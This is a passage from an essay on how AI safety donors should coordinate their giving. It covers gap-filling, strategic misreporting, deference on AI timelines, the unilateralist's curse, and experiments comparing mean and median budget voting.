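That makes information about other donors valuable, but Kaufman's greatest worry was that it also gives donors a reason to hide or misreport their own giving. Suppose the all-stocks managers falsely announce that they have bought only bonds. If the even-split managers believe them, they will buy only stocks to balance the pool, and the pool will end up 100% stocks. Kaufman feared that Open Philanthropy might make its grants secret, or that people might lie in surveys about where they give.

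Simnegar replied that this comes from applying game theory to donations in general and isn't specific to the portfolio argument. A donor who only wants to avoid funding what others would have funded anyway already has a reason to hide their values and give secretly after everyone else. Simnegar agreed that these would be awful norms and that nobody should take strategic giving that far.

The reply is only partly convincing. A donor who worries about being redundant has a reason to hide that she is willing to pay. Gap-filling also gives her a reason to mislead people about which side she supports.

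How much this matters depends on the donor's size. Renault and Trannoy say their earlier work found that in a large population the outcome is the same whether or not people know each other's preferences. One small donor's secrecy has almost no effect on the total. A funder that provides most of the field's money could mislead everyone, but it would have to hide its grants as well as its opinions, because others could compare its claims with the grants they can see.

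### When there are more than two uses

So far we have considered only two options for the money, but real donors choose among many projects. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) studies a case where gap-filling works very well. Each donor in the study's model judges the result by the worst-funded of the charities she cares about, adjusting for how much she thinks each should get. If she thinks charity C should get twice as much as charity D, she halves C's total before comparing the two. Economists call these Leontief preferences.

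In their example, one donor has $900 and cares equally about A, B and C. Another has $100 and cares equally about C and D. If they don't coordinate, each divides her money evenly:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the $900 donor | $300 | $300 | $300 | – |
| From the $100 donor | – | – | $50 | $50 |
| Total | $300 | $300 | $350 | $50 |

The $100 donor's worst-funded charity is D. When she moves her $50 from C to D, the totals become $300, $300, $300 and $100. She is better off because D now has $100 instead of $50. The $900 donor is no worse off, because her worst-funded charities still have $300. Helping either donor further would require taking money from a charity the other needs funded, so the result is efficient.

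The donors can reach these totals by filling gaps in turn, without a plan. Suppose the $100 donor goes first and gives $50 each to C and D. The $900 donor then brings A, B and C up to about $317 each. The $100 donor sees that C now has much more than D and moves her $50 from C to D, which leaves C with about $267. The $900 donor then adjusts her giving so that A, B and C have $300 each, and neither donor wants to change anything after that.

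The donors approach the same four totals from any starting point. Each move takes money from a better-funded charity and gives it to a worse-funded one, which reduces the sum of the squares of the totals, so the donors can't go round in circles. Only one set of totals minimizes that sum. A similar argument works when donors weight charities unequally.

Brandt and colleagues also show that no donor gains by lying about her preferences. Suppose the $900 donor pretends not to care about C, hoping that the $100 donor will pay for it. She gives $450 each to A and B, and the $100 donor gives $50 each to C and D. C now gets $50 instead of $300, which leaves the $900 donor much worse off because C is the worst-funded charity she cares about.

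None of this answers Kaufman's objection. If the even-split managers judge the pool by the smaller of its stock and bond holdings, and the all-stocks managers look only at its stock holdings, the model gives 50/50 again. Both 50/50 and 75/25 are efficient in the sense that no change would help one group without hurting the other.

### Why the good result depends on complements

The donors in this model treat charities as complements, which means extra money for one can't make up for a shortage at another. This may be true of some parts of AI safety. A new method for testing models does little good if no company or regulator uses it, and a regulator can't do much without good tests.

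The model describes the choice between timelines poorly. Work for 2028 and work for 2040 don't need each other in the same way, since only one of the dates can be right. A donor maximizing expected good weights the benefits under each date by its probability and adds them up, so a gain under one can make up for a loss under the other. The model would fit an extremely cautious donor who judged the field only by the scenario it was least prepared for.

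Brandt and colleagues explain that their results don't apply to donors who treat charities as substitutes, or to donors with Cobb–Douglas preferences. The second group includes anyone who accepts the logarithmic returns described earlier. This example uses invented numbers to show what goes wrong.

Two donors, Anna and Ben, have $100,000 each. Both put a weight of 0.4 on work that is useful whenever AI arrives. Anna puts the other 0.6 on short-timeline work, and Ben puts it on long-timeline work. Returns are logarithmic, so each donor gives the next dollar to the kind of work with the highest ratio of that donor's weight to current spending.

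| | Short-timeline work | Long-timeline work | Any-date work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fill gaps | $75,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| They agree to share any-date work | $60,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 |
| Anna commits everything to short-timeline work first | $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 |

When Anna and Ben both fill gaps, any-date work gets too little money because each ignores how their own contribution to it helps the other. Both would prefer the agreement in the second row, so the prisoner's dilemma is a fair comparison here. For each of them, the agreement is as good as having 5.6% more money in every kind of work they care about.

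Gap-filling also gives donors a reason to misrepresent their priorities. If Anna gives everything to short-timeline work, or convinces Ben that she cares about nothing else, he will fund the any-date work himself. She then does even better than under the agreement, and he does worse than if both had filled gaps. If Ben tries the same thing at the same time, any-date work gets no money.

Donors with Leontief preferences and the same weights would also end up at $75,000, $75,000 and $50,000, since they send their next dollar to the same places. But they would be content with that split. Anna, for example, would want $3 of short-timeline work for every $2 of any-date work, and she would have that ratio. The same pattern of donations can therefore be a good or bad result depending on what the donors value, and outsiders can't tell which from the donations alone.

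This matters for the timeline advice because dividing work into short-timeline and long-timeline projects leaves out work that is useful under either, such as keeping a research group's office open or training people. If short-timeline and long-timeline donors each concentrate on their own gap, they are likely to neglect this work, which both groups rank second.

### Rules to stop donors waiting

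Anna's move is a version of what 80,000 Hours calls playing "donor of last resort", a waiting problem it expects within a community. Waiting looks safe because a donor can step in later if nobody else does. But if everyone waits, the project's leaders spend their time on fundraising, find it hard to plan and have to keep larger reserves. Donors also have a reason to talk up a project so that others will fund it instead of them.

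To prevent this, 80,000 Hours recommends two other ways of giving instead. Under its "fair share" rule, donors split the cost in proportion to their annual giving, and no donor covers more than half of a charity's budget, so that the charity doesn't depend too heavily on one person. Under its "threshold" rule, donors fund whatever clearly meets the community's bar.

The fair share rule solves Anna and Ben's problem. They have equal budgets, so if they agree that any-date work should get $80,000, each pays $40,000, which produces the result in the second row of the table. But each is still tempted to cheat. If Anna is sure that Ben will pay his $40,000, she best serves her own priorities by paying only $16,000 and spending the rest on short-timeline work. The agreement lasts only if she values keeping her word, or expects Ben to notice and stop cooperating.

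The fair-share rule also suits donors of similar size. Suppose someone who gives $5,000 a year and a funder that gives $100 million a year both like a $1 million project. The small donor's fair share is about $50. If she applied the rule everywhere, she would divide her $5,000 among 100 such projects and have to investigate each one. 80,000 Hours says it recommends this rule to its key donors, for whom the amounts make more sense.

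The threshold rule is easier for a small donor to use because she only has to compare a project with the weakest one the community would still want to fund, rather than with every alternative. It also lets donors specialise in the areas they know best. 80,000 Hours suggests combining the rules by using the threshold to find projects and fair shares to divide the cost.

The threshold rule can lead to the same gifts as gap-filling. If the best short-timeline opportunities have already been funded, most of the unfunded projects that clear the bar will be on the long-timeline side, and a donor who follows the rule will fund those without calculating a gap. But this works only if donors use the same bar. Someone who expects AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2040 will disagree about which projects clear it, and neither rule provides a way to choose between their estimates.

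## Whether gap-filling counts other people's judgments twice

When two donors disagree about when AI will arrive, each one's estimate is evidence for the other. Kaufman began with this issue when questioning Alice's pool, asking why the other managers wanted only stocks and whether Alice was unthinkingly countering a decision they had considered carefully.

The answer depends on what the managers disagree about. Suppose they all expect the same returns and risks, but the other nine mind losses less than Alice does. Their choice then gives her no new information about the markets, and by buying bonds she is competing with them over whose preferences the portfolio reflects. If they instead disagree about how likely a crash is, she has learned that nine other people looked at the same markets and weren't worried, so she should revise her 70/30 ideal before she works out the gap.

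Disagreements about timelines are partly about facts and partly about values. When transformative AI will arrive is a question of fact, and so, largely, is how much a project would achieve if it arrived on a given date. But one commenter who favours short-timeline work, responding to the essay on broad timelines that Forethought published, was most sympathetic to a counterargument that is partly about values. The argument is that much of the field's effort should go to "better futures" (making the future good, beyond avoiding catastrophe), and that such work does more good if AI comes later.

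80,000 Hours argues that even when donors disagree about values, they have reason to take each other's views into account. If someone similar to you strongly values an outcome, that is a reason to doubt your own values and give the outcome some weight. This seems a weaker reason to change your mind than a disagreement about facts, because it is harder to say what would make another donor better informed about values. Whether gap-filling counts other people's judgments twice has to be settled by looking at how it treats their forecasts.

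### Eleven funders

Suppose ten funders have equal budgets. Eight are sure timelines are short and give only to short-timeline work, and two are sure they are long and give only to long-timeline work, so the field's split is 80/20. An eleventh donor studies the question and concludes that the split should be 50/50, so she sees long-timeline work as underfunded by 30 percentage points.

But she has no particular reason to think her view is right and the others are wrong. If she weights all eleven views equally, eight put the short side's proper share at 100%, two put it at 0% and hers puts it at 50%. The average is 8.5/11, or about 77%, so her ideal split becomes 77/23 and the gap shrinks to about 3 points.

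More generally, let A be the short side's actual share, x the share she would choose on her own evidence, and n the number of other funders, who have equal budgets and give according to their own evidence. Then

pooled ideal = (nA + x) / (n + 1)

gap on the long side = A − pooled ideal = (A − x) / (n + 1)

Here the gap is 30/11, or 2.7 points.

This calculation uses the other funders' choices twice, once as evidence about the ideal split and once as the starting point for measuring the gap. That isn't double counting, because the two uses serve different purposes. Similarly, someone who finds £80 in the envelope for a colleague's leaving present learns both roughly what people think the present should cost and how much is left to raise, and it makes sense to use both.

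A small donor in this position still gives everything to long-timeline work. Her pooled ideal always lies between the actual split and her own figure, so deferring to the others makes the gap smaller without reversing it. A good project can outweigh a smaller gap more easily. With logarithmic returns, a long-timeline dollar is worth four times as much as a short-timeline dollar if the ideal is 50/50, but only about 1.2 times as much if it is 77/23. She should therefore turn down a short-timeline project three times as good as the usual next one if the ideal is 50/50, but fund one that is just 25% better than usual if it is 77/23.

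Equal weights are only one possibility. If she has studied timelines much more closely than the others and trusts her own view as much as all ten of theirs together, her ideal is 65/35 and the gap is 15 points. But she can't treat the size of the disagreement as a pure measure of opportunity. A big difference does mean a big gap, but it may also mean that she has missed something. *Total funding by cause area*, written by a donor, asks readers whether it makes sense to give where the donor expects to differ most from the community.

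Funders' budgets also differ much more than their knowledge does. Suppose one of the eight short-timeline funders has as much money as the other nine funders combined. The field's split is then 89/11. The eleven views haven't changed, so the pooled ideal is still 77/23 and the gap is about 12 points. Most of that gap comes from one funder's wealth, and the eleventh donor can help fill it without overriding anybody's judgment. The large funder might deserve more than one vote if its staff have done more research, but its budget is a poor measure of that.

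### Impressions and considered views

So far, every funder has given according to an impression, which is what a person concludes from their own evidence. A considered view also gives weight to what others think. MichaelA (2021) explains in *Independent impressions* that an impression can reflect other people's reasons, but not the mere fact that they believe something.

MichaelA tries to report impressions openly but act on considered views. For example, MichaelA had the impression that an unrecoverable dystopia might well be more likely than extinction, and that people should give such risks more priority. Few people who had thought hard about existential risk agreed, so MichaelA gave the idea less weight in research and career decisions but kept mentioning it. If people report only their considered views, a community can keep repeating its own conclusions and become too sure of them.

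A commenter called xccf thought there was also a case for acting on impressions. If everyone does, the community's work will reflect the aggregate of their impressions, which is a decent first approximation to what the community ought to believe. For example, if the eleventh of the eleven funders had the same budget as the others and gave 50/50, the field would end up at exactly the pooled view of 77/23 without anyone having to calculate it. xccf also thought that people who all act on a similar considered view may put too much into the most likely scenario.

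MichaelA replied that people's skills differ, so it can be best for Alice to work on the problem Bob thinks is more important if she is much better suited to it. That matters less for donors, because money is easier to move between problems than labour is. MichaelA also objected that hardly anyone has time to form a well-informed impression about everything that bears on their decisions, and this does apply to donors. Someone who has spent an afternoon reading about AI timelines probably shouldn't ignore other people's opinions when deciding where to give.

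MichaelA also thought a community could avoid crowding into one scenario by tracking its uncertainty and taking a portfolio approach. xccf pointed out that people then need to know where resources are already going.

Either practice can work if everyone follows it. If the first ten funders had pooled their views and each given 80/20, the field would still be split 80/20, and the eleventh donor's calculation would be the same. Problems arise when some funders act on impressions and others on considered views.

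### When the same judgment does count twice

Suppose the eight short-timeline funders average all ten funders' impressions and arrive at a considered view of 80/20. Each of the eight now divides its budget 80/20. The other two keep giving only to long-timeline work, so the field's split becomes 64/36.

Nobody's impression has changed, so the pooled ideal is still 77/23. Short-timeline work is now 13 points below its share of that ideal. The eleventh donor should therefore give to short-timeline work, even though her own impression favours long-timeline work more than the field does.

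The two long-timeline funders' judgment is counted twice in the long side's 36 points. Their own money accounts for 20 points. The remaining 16 come from the other eight funders, who moved a fifth of their money because of the two funders' opinion.

If the eleventh donor doesn't realise this, she may think the eight funders reached 80/20 on their own. She would then calculate a pooled ideal of 63/37 and give to the long side. That would be correct if they had reached 80/20 independently, so she can't tell from the grants alone which side to give to.

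Gap-filling by the eight makes their grants even harder to interpret. If their impression is 80/20 in favor of short timelines and the other two give only to long-timeline work, the eight will put all their money into short-timeline work, just as they would if they were certain that timelines are short.

| Impression of the eight | How the eight give | Field's short share | Pooled ideal | Side the eleventh donor should fund |
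|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | By impression | 80% | 77% | Long, by 3 points |
| 100/0 | By considered view (80/20) | 64% | 77% | Short, by 13 points |
| 80/20 | By impression | 64% | 63% | Long, by 1 point |
| 80/20 | By filling gaps | 80% | 63% | Long, by 17 points |

Besides checking funding records, the donor therefore has to find out what the main funders would believe if they set other people's opinions aside, and whether they give based on those beliefs.

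They may not be able to tell her exactly. The commenter who favours short-timeline work reported a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five. In a footnote, the commenter explained that these figures were somewhat closer to an impression than to a considered view, to avoid encouraging people to defer to one another in a chain. The commenter found the two hard to separate because the impression itself came from talking to many people. Deferring made the distribution a bit wider and the median later, but not by enough to matter much. If deferring changes most funders' views this little, confusing the two will cause a smaller error than in the example, where deferring moved the eight funders by 20 points.

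### Copied judgments

Counting eleven views equally also assumes that the eleven people reached them independently. Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who gave dates for advanced AI had worked them out for themselves. Everyone might be treating everyone else's dates as independent evidence when all of it came from the same people, at a rough guess ten of them. Clarke worried that this would make people too confident, and that groups who mostly talked to one another would converge without good reason.

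A commenter on Clarke's post gave an example from 2018, when more than a dozen people said that AI was about to reach a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying so. The commenter talked to a couple of those trusted people, who had heard it from others and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The dozen opinions therefore provided little more evidence than one, although the prediction came true about a year later.

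Copying can change the eleventh donor's answer a lot. If all eight short-timeline funders took their view from the same report, she might count them as one. Pooling that view with the two long-timeline views and her own gives an ideal of about 38/62. The gap on the long side is then 42 points, larger than the one she saw before deferring to anybody. If the two long-timeline funders also share a source, the pooled ideal is 50/50. The eight should probably count as somewhere between one and eight views, since some may have checked the report before accepting it.

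Whether judgments are independent also affects how to combine them. Another of Clarke's commenters described a rule under which a person with no earlier evidence multiplies their own odds by another person's. Suppose a donor starts at even odds and meets ten people who each think short timelines are 60% likely, or odds of 3 to 2. If each has separate evidence, multiplying gives odds of about 58 to 1, or 98%. If all ten got their 60% from one report, she should end up at 60%.

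The economist Sobel argues that people who share information can reasonably reach a more extreme position together than the average of their individual ones. So the average of 77/23 isn't the only reasonable way to pool the eleven views, but it is a cautious choice for a donor who can't tell how much of the evidence is shared.

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reported a survey that partly tested the suspicion about copying. In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and the related forum LessWrong named the people they deferred to most on timelines. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Clarke grouped Cotra with two other people and a forecasting report because their views rested on similar assumptions or arguments.

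Clarke was surprised by how many different people the respondents named and by how many said they relied on their own view, though some may have said this because it sounds impressive. The respondents were volunteers, and the survey is too old to show whom AI safety funders follow now. It does suggest that ten was too low a guess for that group, and that counting every person separately would also be wrong.

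Funders can share a bias without copying each other. One commenter on Clarke's first post compared the problem to asking string theorists whether string theory is true. They know the most about it, but few of them would have entered the field if they had thought it was false. Similarly, people who expected AI to matter only in the distant future were less likely to become AI safety funders, so funders' timelines may be too short on average. A donor who suspects this can give some weight to the views of informed people outside the field.

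### When a gap is a rejection

Funders' choices are also evidence about the quality of projects. Long-timeline work may be short of money because funders examined the available projects and found them weak. One commenter in the discussion that Kaufman joined had run into this while making a grant decision. The other funders in a community are often the people whose judgment you trust most, so their decision to pass over a project is arguably a reason not to fund it.

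An example with invented numbers shows how much a funder's rejections can matter. Suppose half of all long-timeline projects are good, and an experienced funder supports 70% of the good ones it reviews and 20% of the bad ones. Only 27% of the projects it turns down are good, so a donor who fills the gap by picking from those will usually choose badly. If the funder never reviewed the projects, 50% of them are good.

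Many gaps arise for reasons unrelated to quality. The funder may not have enough staff to review more applications, or, like Good Ventures, may have left an area for reasons of its own. A comment under *lukeprog's quick takes*, a forum thread by an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, describes how the meaning of a missing grant can change. Good Ventures used to accept almost every grant Open Philanthropy recommended, so when Open Philanthropy didn't recommend one, outsiders could roughly assume that most of its staff thought the money would do more good elsewhere. The commenter thought the relationship had since changed so much that even the phrase "OP is funding X" had become confusing.

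An applicant can usually tell a donor whether a large funder reviewed the project, and sometimes why it said no. The reason matters because it can lead to another kind of double counting. If the funder thought the team was weak, that is new information for the donor. But if it turned down a ten-year programme because it expects transformative AI in 2028, the rejection only reflects its view about timelines, and a donor who has already included that view in her pooled ideal shouldn't also hold it against the project.

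### When one donor is enough

A donor who looks for projects that others have refused also faces a selection problem, even if her judgment is as good as theirs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations where any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best, but they make errors in estimating the action's value. The person who goes ahead is the one with the highest estimate, which is likely to be too high.

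In their model, a project has true value V, and each of N people sees V plus a random error. If F(d) is the probability that an error is smaller than d, the probability that at least one person thinks the project is worthwhile is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N

If a harmful project has V = −1 and funders' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one funder working alone would support it 16% of the time. The chance that at least one funder supports it rises to about 50% with four funders and 82% with ten.

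This is less of a worry than it looks for the division between short-timeline and long-timeline work. That split depends on something like the average of everyone's judgments, not on any one gift, and averages tend to get more accurate as a group grows. Whether a particular project goes ahead, by contrast, can depend on the most enthusiastic donor.

So the curse matters most for projects that are cheap, hard to undo and capable of doing harm. The campaign in Cotton-Barratt's example, telling everyone that AI is definitely five years away, is one of these, because a single donor could pay for it and the harm would fall on the whole field. A small research grant that goes badly mostly just wastes the money.

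Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can follow it by sharing evidence and reasoning with the others, or by each asking what the project would be worth if their own estimate were the highest in the group. In a version of the model where the true values of projects also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, someone deciding alone should go ahead with any project they estimate to be worth more than zero. With two people, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

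People can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide, for instance by acting only if they think a majority of those able to act would approve. But as Bostrom and colleagues note, people who judged an idea to be bad may never have developed the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those who can carry it out is biased in its favour. A donor who asks only specialists in long-timeline work about a long-timeline project has the same problem.

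Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection to this caution, which is that much of what people now regard as progress began with someone who ignored the majority. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this as a concession that history doesn't support the principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones, and that earlier societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of it. Neither reply shows that conformity would have been better. For example, a majority of funders ten years ago might well have turned down the new field of AI governance.

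Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, offers a more useful test, which is whether a later step will catch a mistake. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later stages of testing will look for such problems. Armstrong thought the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three. By this test, a donor can be fairly bold with a first grant to a new research group, because the next funder will look at the results. The donor should be much more careful with anything that takes effect as soon as somebody funds it.

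### Averages and medians

Majority voting prevents a group's most enthusiastic member from deciding the outcome, but it discards a lot of information. If the eleven funders voted on how to split the field's money, the eight who are sure of short timelines would win every vote to move money towards their side. The result would be 100/0, the median of the eleven views, even if the other three funders had excellent evidence.

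The average uses everyone's evidence, and if people's errors are honest, independent and normally distributed, the average of a large group's estimates has a typical error about a fifth smaller than the median's. But any rule that takes the mean gives people a reason to exaggerate. *Conflicts and Common Interests in Committees*, by Li, Rosen and Suen, found that committee members with conflicting preferences exaggerate their private information. Voting limits this manipulation but conveys the information more crudely.

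*Continuous decisions by a committee* (Rosar, 2015) compared taking the average of members' reports with taking the median, for a group whose members hold different private information and whose preferences partly depend on what the others know. When the information is uniformly distributed, the average gives better results than the median for a group of any size, provided that the designer chooses the best set of permitted reports. For large groups, this result extends to a general class of other distributions. An earlier thesis, *Essays in mechanism design* (Rosar, 2007), concluded that a group should never disregard the most extreme positions but should limit how far any one member can move the decision.

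The limit matters because without one people go to extremes, as Renault and Trannoy's taxpayers do. *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction* (2019) models groups of eleven in which everyone outside a narrow middle range reports 0 or 1, so the reports show which side people are on but not how strongly the evidence supports that side.

Other recent work is more favorable to the median. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (2026) proves that, among rules that treat people alike and never reward lying, taking the median separately on each dimension has the best worst-case performance. This doesn't contradict Rosar's result, because a plain average can reward lying and so isn't among the rules compared. *Collective Intelligence through Aggregation* (2026), which also considers how well different rules track the truth, finds that the median method is imperfect but performs reasonably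 well.

When donors give independently from equal budgets, the combined split is the average of their individual splits, and nothing limits how far each donor can exaggerate. If Kaufman's two groups of managers disagree because they have different evidence, honest giving uses what both groups know, and the 75/25 pool is a reasonable estimate of the best split. That advantage is mostly lost once everyone fills gaps. The designer of Rosar's committee can restrict what members report, but donors have nobody who can restrict their giving in the same way.

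## What experiments on shared budgets found

If the theory is right, nearly everyone who shares a budget under the mean rule will put their whole share on one side. Giving records are a poor test of this, because a donor who gives everything to one side may be filling a gap or may just prefer that side. In a laboratory, economists can assign each participant an ideal split and pay them according to how close the group's result comes to it. Because the economists know what each person wants, they can see whether people ask for something else.

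### Three projects and five people

For *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) recruited 120 people, mainly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. Groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects. Each person had an assigned ideal division, such as 20, 20 and 60, and proposed a division. They earned €2 if the result matched their ideal exactly, but only €0.42 if 10 units went to the wrong project. For each set of ideals, a group played five rounds in which people knew only their own ideal and three in which they knew everyone's. After each round they saw the result but not each other's proposals.

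In half the sessions, the result was the mean of the five proposals. Leaving out one role for which honesty was the best strategy, only 5.7% of proposals were honest. When people didn't know each other's ideals, the share fell from 21% in the first round with a new set of ideals to 2% by the fifth. About 36% of proposals exactly matched game theory's prediction, and 49% were at least close. People were less honest and matched the prediction more often when they knew what the others wanted.

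The theory did well when a person's best move was to ask for everything to go to the project she already liked most. One of the four sets of ideals was harder:

| Person | Ideal for projects 1, 2 and 3 | Equilibrium proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 20, 70 | 0, 0, 100 |
| 2 | 20, 10, 70 | 0, 0, 100 |
| 3 | 20, 20, 60 | 0, 0, 100 |
| 4 | 30, 15, 55 | 100, 0, 0 |
| 5 | 15, 30, 55 | 0, 100, 0 |

All five want project 3 to get more than half the money. But the first three people's proposals already give it 60 units, more than person 4 wants, so she does best by proposing nothing for it. If the others propose what the table shows, she earns €0.42 by proposing everything for project 1, €0.25 by proposing her real ideal and €0.22 by proposing everything for project 3.

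With these ideals, only 11% of proposals matched the equilibrium, compared with about 44% for the other three sets. People were still responding to what they saw, since 28% of proposals were the best reply to the previous round's result, but that was also lower than the 47% across all four sets.

Person 4 is in the same position as Alice, who wants the pool to be mostly stocks but should buy only bonds. The experiment is good evidence that people will exaggerate in favour of what they like most, but much weaker evidence that they will abandon their favourite because others have overfunded it, as gap-filling can require.

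### Honesty under the median rule

The other sessions used a normalized median rule, which takes the middle proposal for each project and scales the three figures to add up to 100. For example, middle figures of 10, 10 and 60 become 12.5, 12.5 and 75.

Honesty was an equilibrium strategy for 18 of the 20 roles, yet only 19% of proposals were honest. Most of the dishonesty was harmless. A person whose figures are far from the middle can often change them without changing the result, and 60% of proposals would have served the proposer as well as any other if everyone else had been honest. People were honest more often when their proposals mattered. Among those who knew the others' ideals, 42% of proposals from people in the pivotal roles were honest, compared with 19% from everyone else.

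In two roles, a person could get exactly her ideal by telling the right lie, but nobody found either lie. Someone who wanted 20, 20 and 60, for example, could get it by proposing 35, 35 and 30. Caragiannis, Christodoulou and Protopapas (2022), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees*, describe people in this experiment as frequently sincere under the median rule, but that was the experiment's prediction, not its result.

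People earned on average €0.39 a round under the median rule and €0.33 under the mean rule, although the two rules had the same equilibrium results. A result is efficient if no other division would help somebody without hurting anyone else. When people knew each other's ideals, 89% of results were efficient under the median rule and 65% under the mean rule. Bilodeau found that no group of taxpayers could all gain by changing how they give, but that applies only once everyone has found the best choice for themselves given what the others are doing. The groups in these experiments often hadn't.

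Donors can't switch to a median rule because each controls their own money. But the mean rule's results show that people who misjudge how to offset each other can leave money in places none of them would choose.

A few participants also tried to deceive the others. They explained after the mean-rule sessions that they had accepted a lower payment in one round to mislead the group and earn more in the next. Kaufman feared that donors would do something similar on a larger scale.

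### Choosing a point between two extremes

Dividing money between two uses is simpler, because one number describes the split. In *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) studied votes on how much of a public good to provide, where the mean vote set the amount. They found that voters exaggerated fairly mildly, and that the results fell between what honest and fully strategic voting would have produced.

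Later experiments found more strategic behavior. In *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible*, De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues (2018) put 168 students in Milan into groups of 21. Each student had a position between 0 and 20 and chose a number in the same range. The result was the average of the group's numbers, and students earned more the closer it was to their position. Where the honest and strategic choices differed, 44% of choices were at the extreme on the student's own side, as the theory predicts, and 9% were honest. The proportions were about the same when students didn't know how the others' positions were distributed, which is relevant to donors because they rarely know each other's ideals.

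Students near the centre went to the extreme only 23% of the time, compared with 44% for those further out and 58% for those nearest the ends. In theory, people with moderate views have the most room to gain from this strategy. A student at 9 who chooses 0 lowers the average by 0.43, while a student at 2 lowers it by only 0.10 by doing so. But the student at 9 is much less sure whether the average will be above or below 9, and if she guesses wrong, she pushes it further from where she wants it. A donor whose ideal split is close to the actual one has the same problem.

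In *Trimming extreme opinions in preference aggregation*, Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019) tested whether ignoring the most extreme votes makes people more honest. At the University of Cyprus, 135 students played about 80 rounds in groups of five. Each had a different ideal result between 1 and 100, and earned 100 points minus the distance between that ideal and the group's result. The students could see each other's ideals and votes, and could keep changing their own votes for 20 to 25 seconds. They earned about €15 on average.

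| How the votes were combined | Average distance from a person's vote to their ideal | Average distance from the result to the middle person's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five | 20.3 | 17.0 |
| Mean after dropping the highest and lowest | 19.5 | 13.3 |
| Median | 12.5 | 2.3 |

Dropping the highest and lowest votes barely changed how much people exaggerated overall, but it did change the results. Suppose five people's ideals are 5, 15, 25, 65 and 85 on a scale from 0 to 100. Under the plain mean, the first three vote 0 and the other two vote 100, so the result is 40. If one vote is dropped at each end, people still gain by exaggerating, and the remaining two 0s and one 100 average 33. The median rule gives 25, the middle person's ideal. A community that averages its members' opinions to set an ideal split therefore can't count on dropping the highest and lowest answers to keep members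 honest.

The theory predicted the results of the two averaging rules well but not perfectly. Louis and colleagues found that the results were roughly a mixture of the strategic prediction (77%) and the result that honest votes would have produced (23%). Even with everyone's votes on screen, groups using the plain mean missed the predicted result by an average of 4.6 points. Donors working from last year's grants have much less information, so they will probably miss by more.

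Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that dropping extreme votes can reduce favouritism. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, analysed 29,383 scores from freeski halfpipe, where judges rate each run out of 100. Until the 2018/19 season the score was the average of all the judges' marks, and since then officials have dropped the highest and lowest. Before the change, judges gave skiers from their own country 0.37 points more than the other judges did. Afterwards the difference was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero. The fall wasn't statistically significant across the whole sample, so it may be partly chance.

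If the effect is real, reputation could explain why it appeared among judges but not students. The official results identify each judge and mark the dropped scores. Donors who publish their grants might feel some of the same pressure, although they aren't expected to be neutral as judges are.

### A bike workshop and a garden

The experiment closest to real giving produced the least strategic behaviour. For *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations* (2022), Puppe and Rollmann emailed 510 people from the Karlsruhe laboratory's volunteer pool in July 2017, divided into 30 groups of 17. Each group split a real €100 donation between two campus projects, a bike repair workshop and a community garden. Half the groups used the mean vote and half used the median vote. Nobody was paid, and people voted according to their own opinions. In total, 140 people voted, an average of between four and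 five per group.

If people exaggerate under the mean rule, their votes should be more spread out than under the median rule. Puppe and Rollmann found no significant difference in the spread or in the votes generally. Only five of the 74 people who voted under the mean rule said they had asked for something other than what they wanted. Four had exaggerated in roughly the way that is optimal in theory. The fifth thought 50/50 was the right split and expected the bike workshop to get €70. Gap-filling would have meant giving the workshop nothing, but he voted to give it €80 because he would probably never use the garden.

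Some voters may not have admitted to exaggerating, and 15 groups per rule is a small sample. Still, the difference from the laboratory results is large. Practice may explain some of it, since each laboratory participant made 24 proposals and saw the result of every round, while the students on campus voted only once.

Motives may matter too. The laboratory participants' only obvious reason to care about the result was the money they earned when it was close to an assigned number. The students dividing the €100 may also have wanted to express an opinion or be fair to people who liked the other project.

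They also knew little about what the others would do. On average, mean-rule voters expected the bike workshop to get €62, and it got €65. But the correlation between a person's guess and her own group's decision was only 0.06, so someone who wanted a 65/35 split had little idea whether her group would give the workshop too much or too little.

### From students to donors

None of these experiments involved AI safety donors. The laboratory studies show that people can work out how to offset others when they know the rule, have a clear target and see the result within minutes. A donor has to choose her own ideal split, has little information about the actual one, and may wait a year for new figures. Nobody tells her afterward whether her ideal was right. Krumer and colleagues also quote a more general objection from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who said that experiments usually pay very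 little and ask people to make unfamiliar decisions.

A small donor also controls a much smaller share of the result than the participants in the laboratory did. Each participant controlled a fifth in Karlsruhe and Cyprus, and a 21st in Milan. In the earlier example of a field that spends $200 million, a donor with $100,000 controls about 0.05%. She has less reason to spend time on strategy, because even a perfect choice hardly changes the split.

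Participants were also dividing money that came from the researchers, or moving a number on a scale. A donor gives up her own money, and all of it goes to the organisations she picks. That probably makes it harder to give everything to the side she would fund less if she controlled the whole budget. But people who have read the advice and agree with it already know the strategy, which the students had to discover for themselves.

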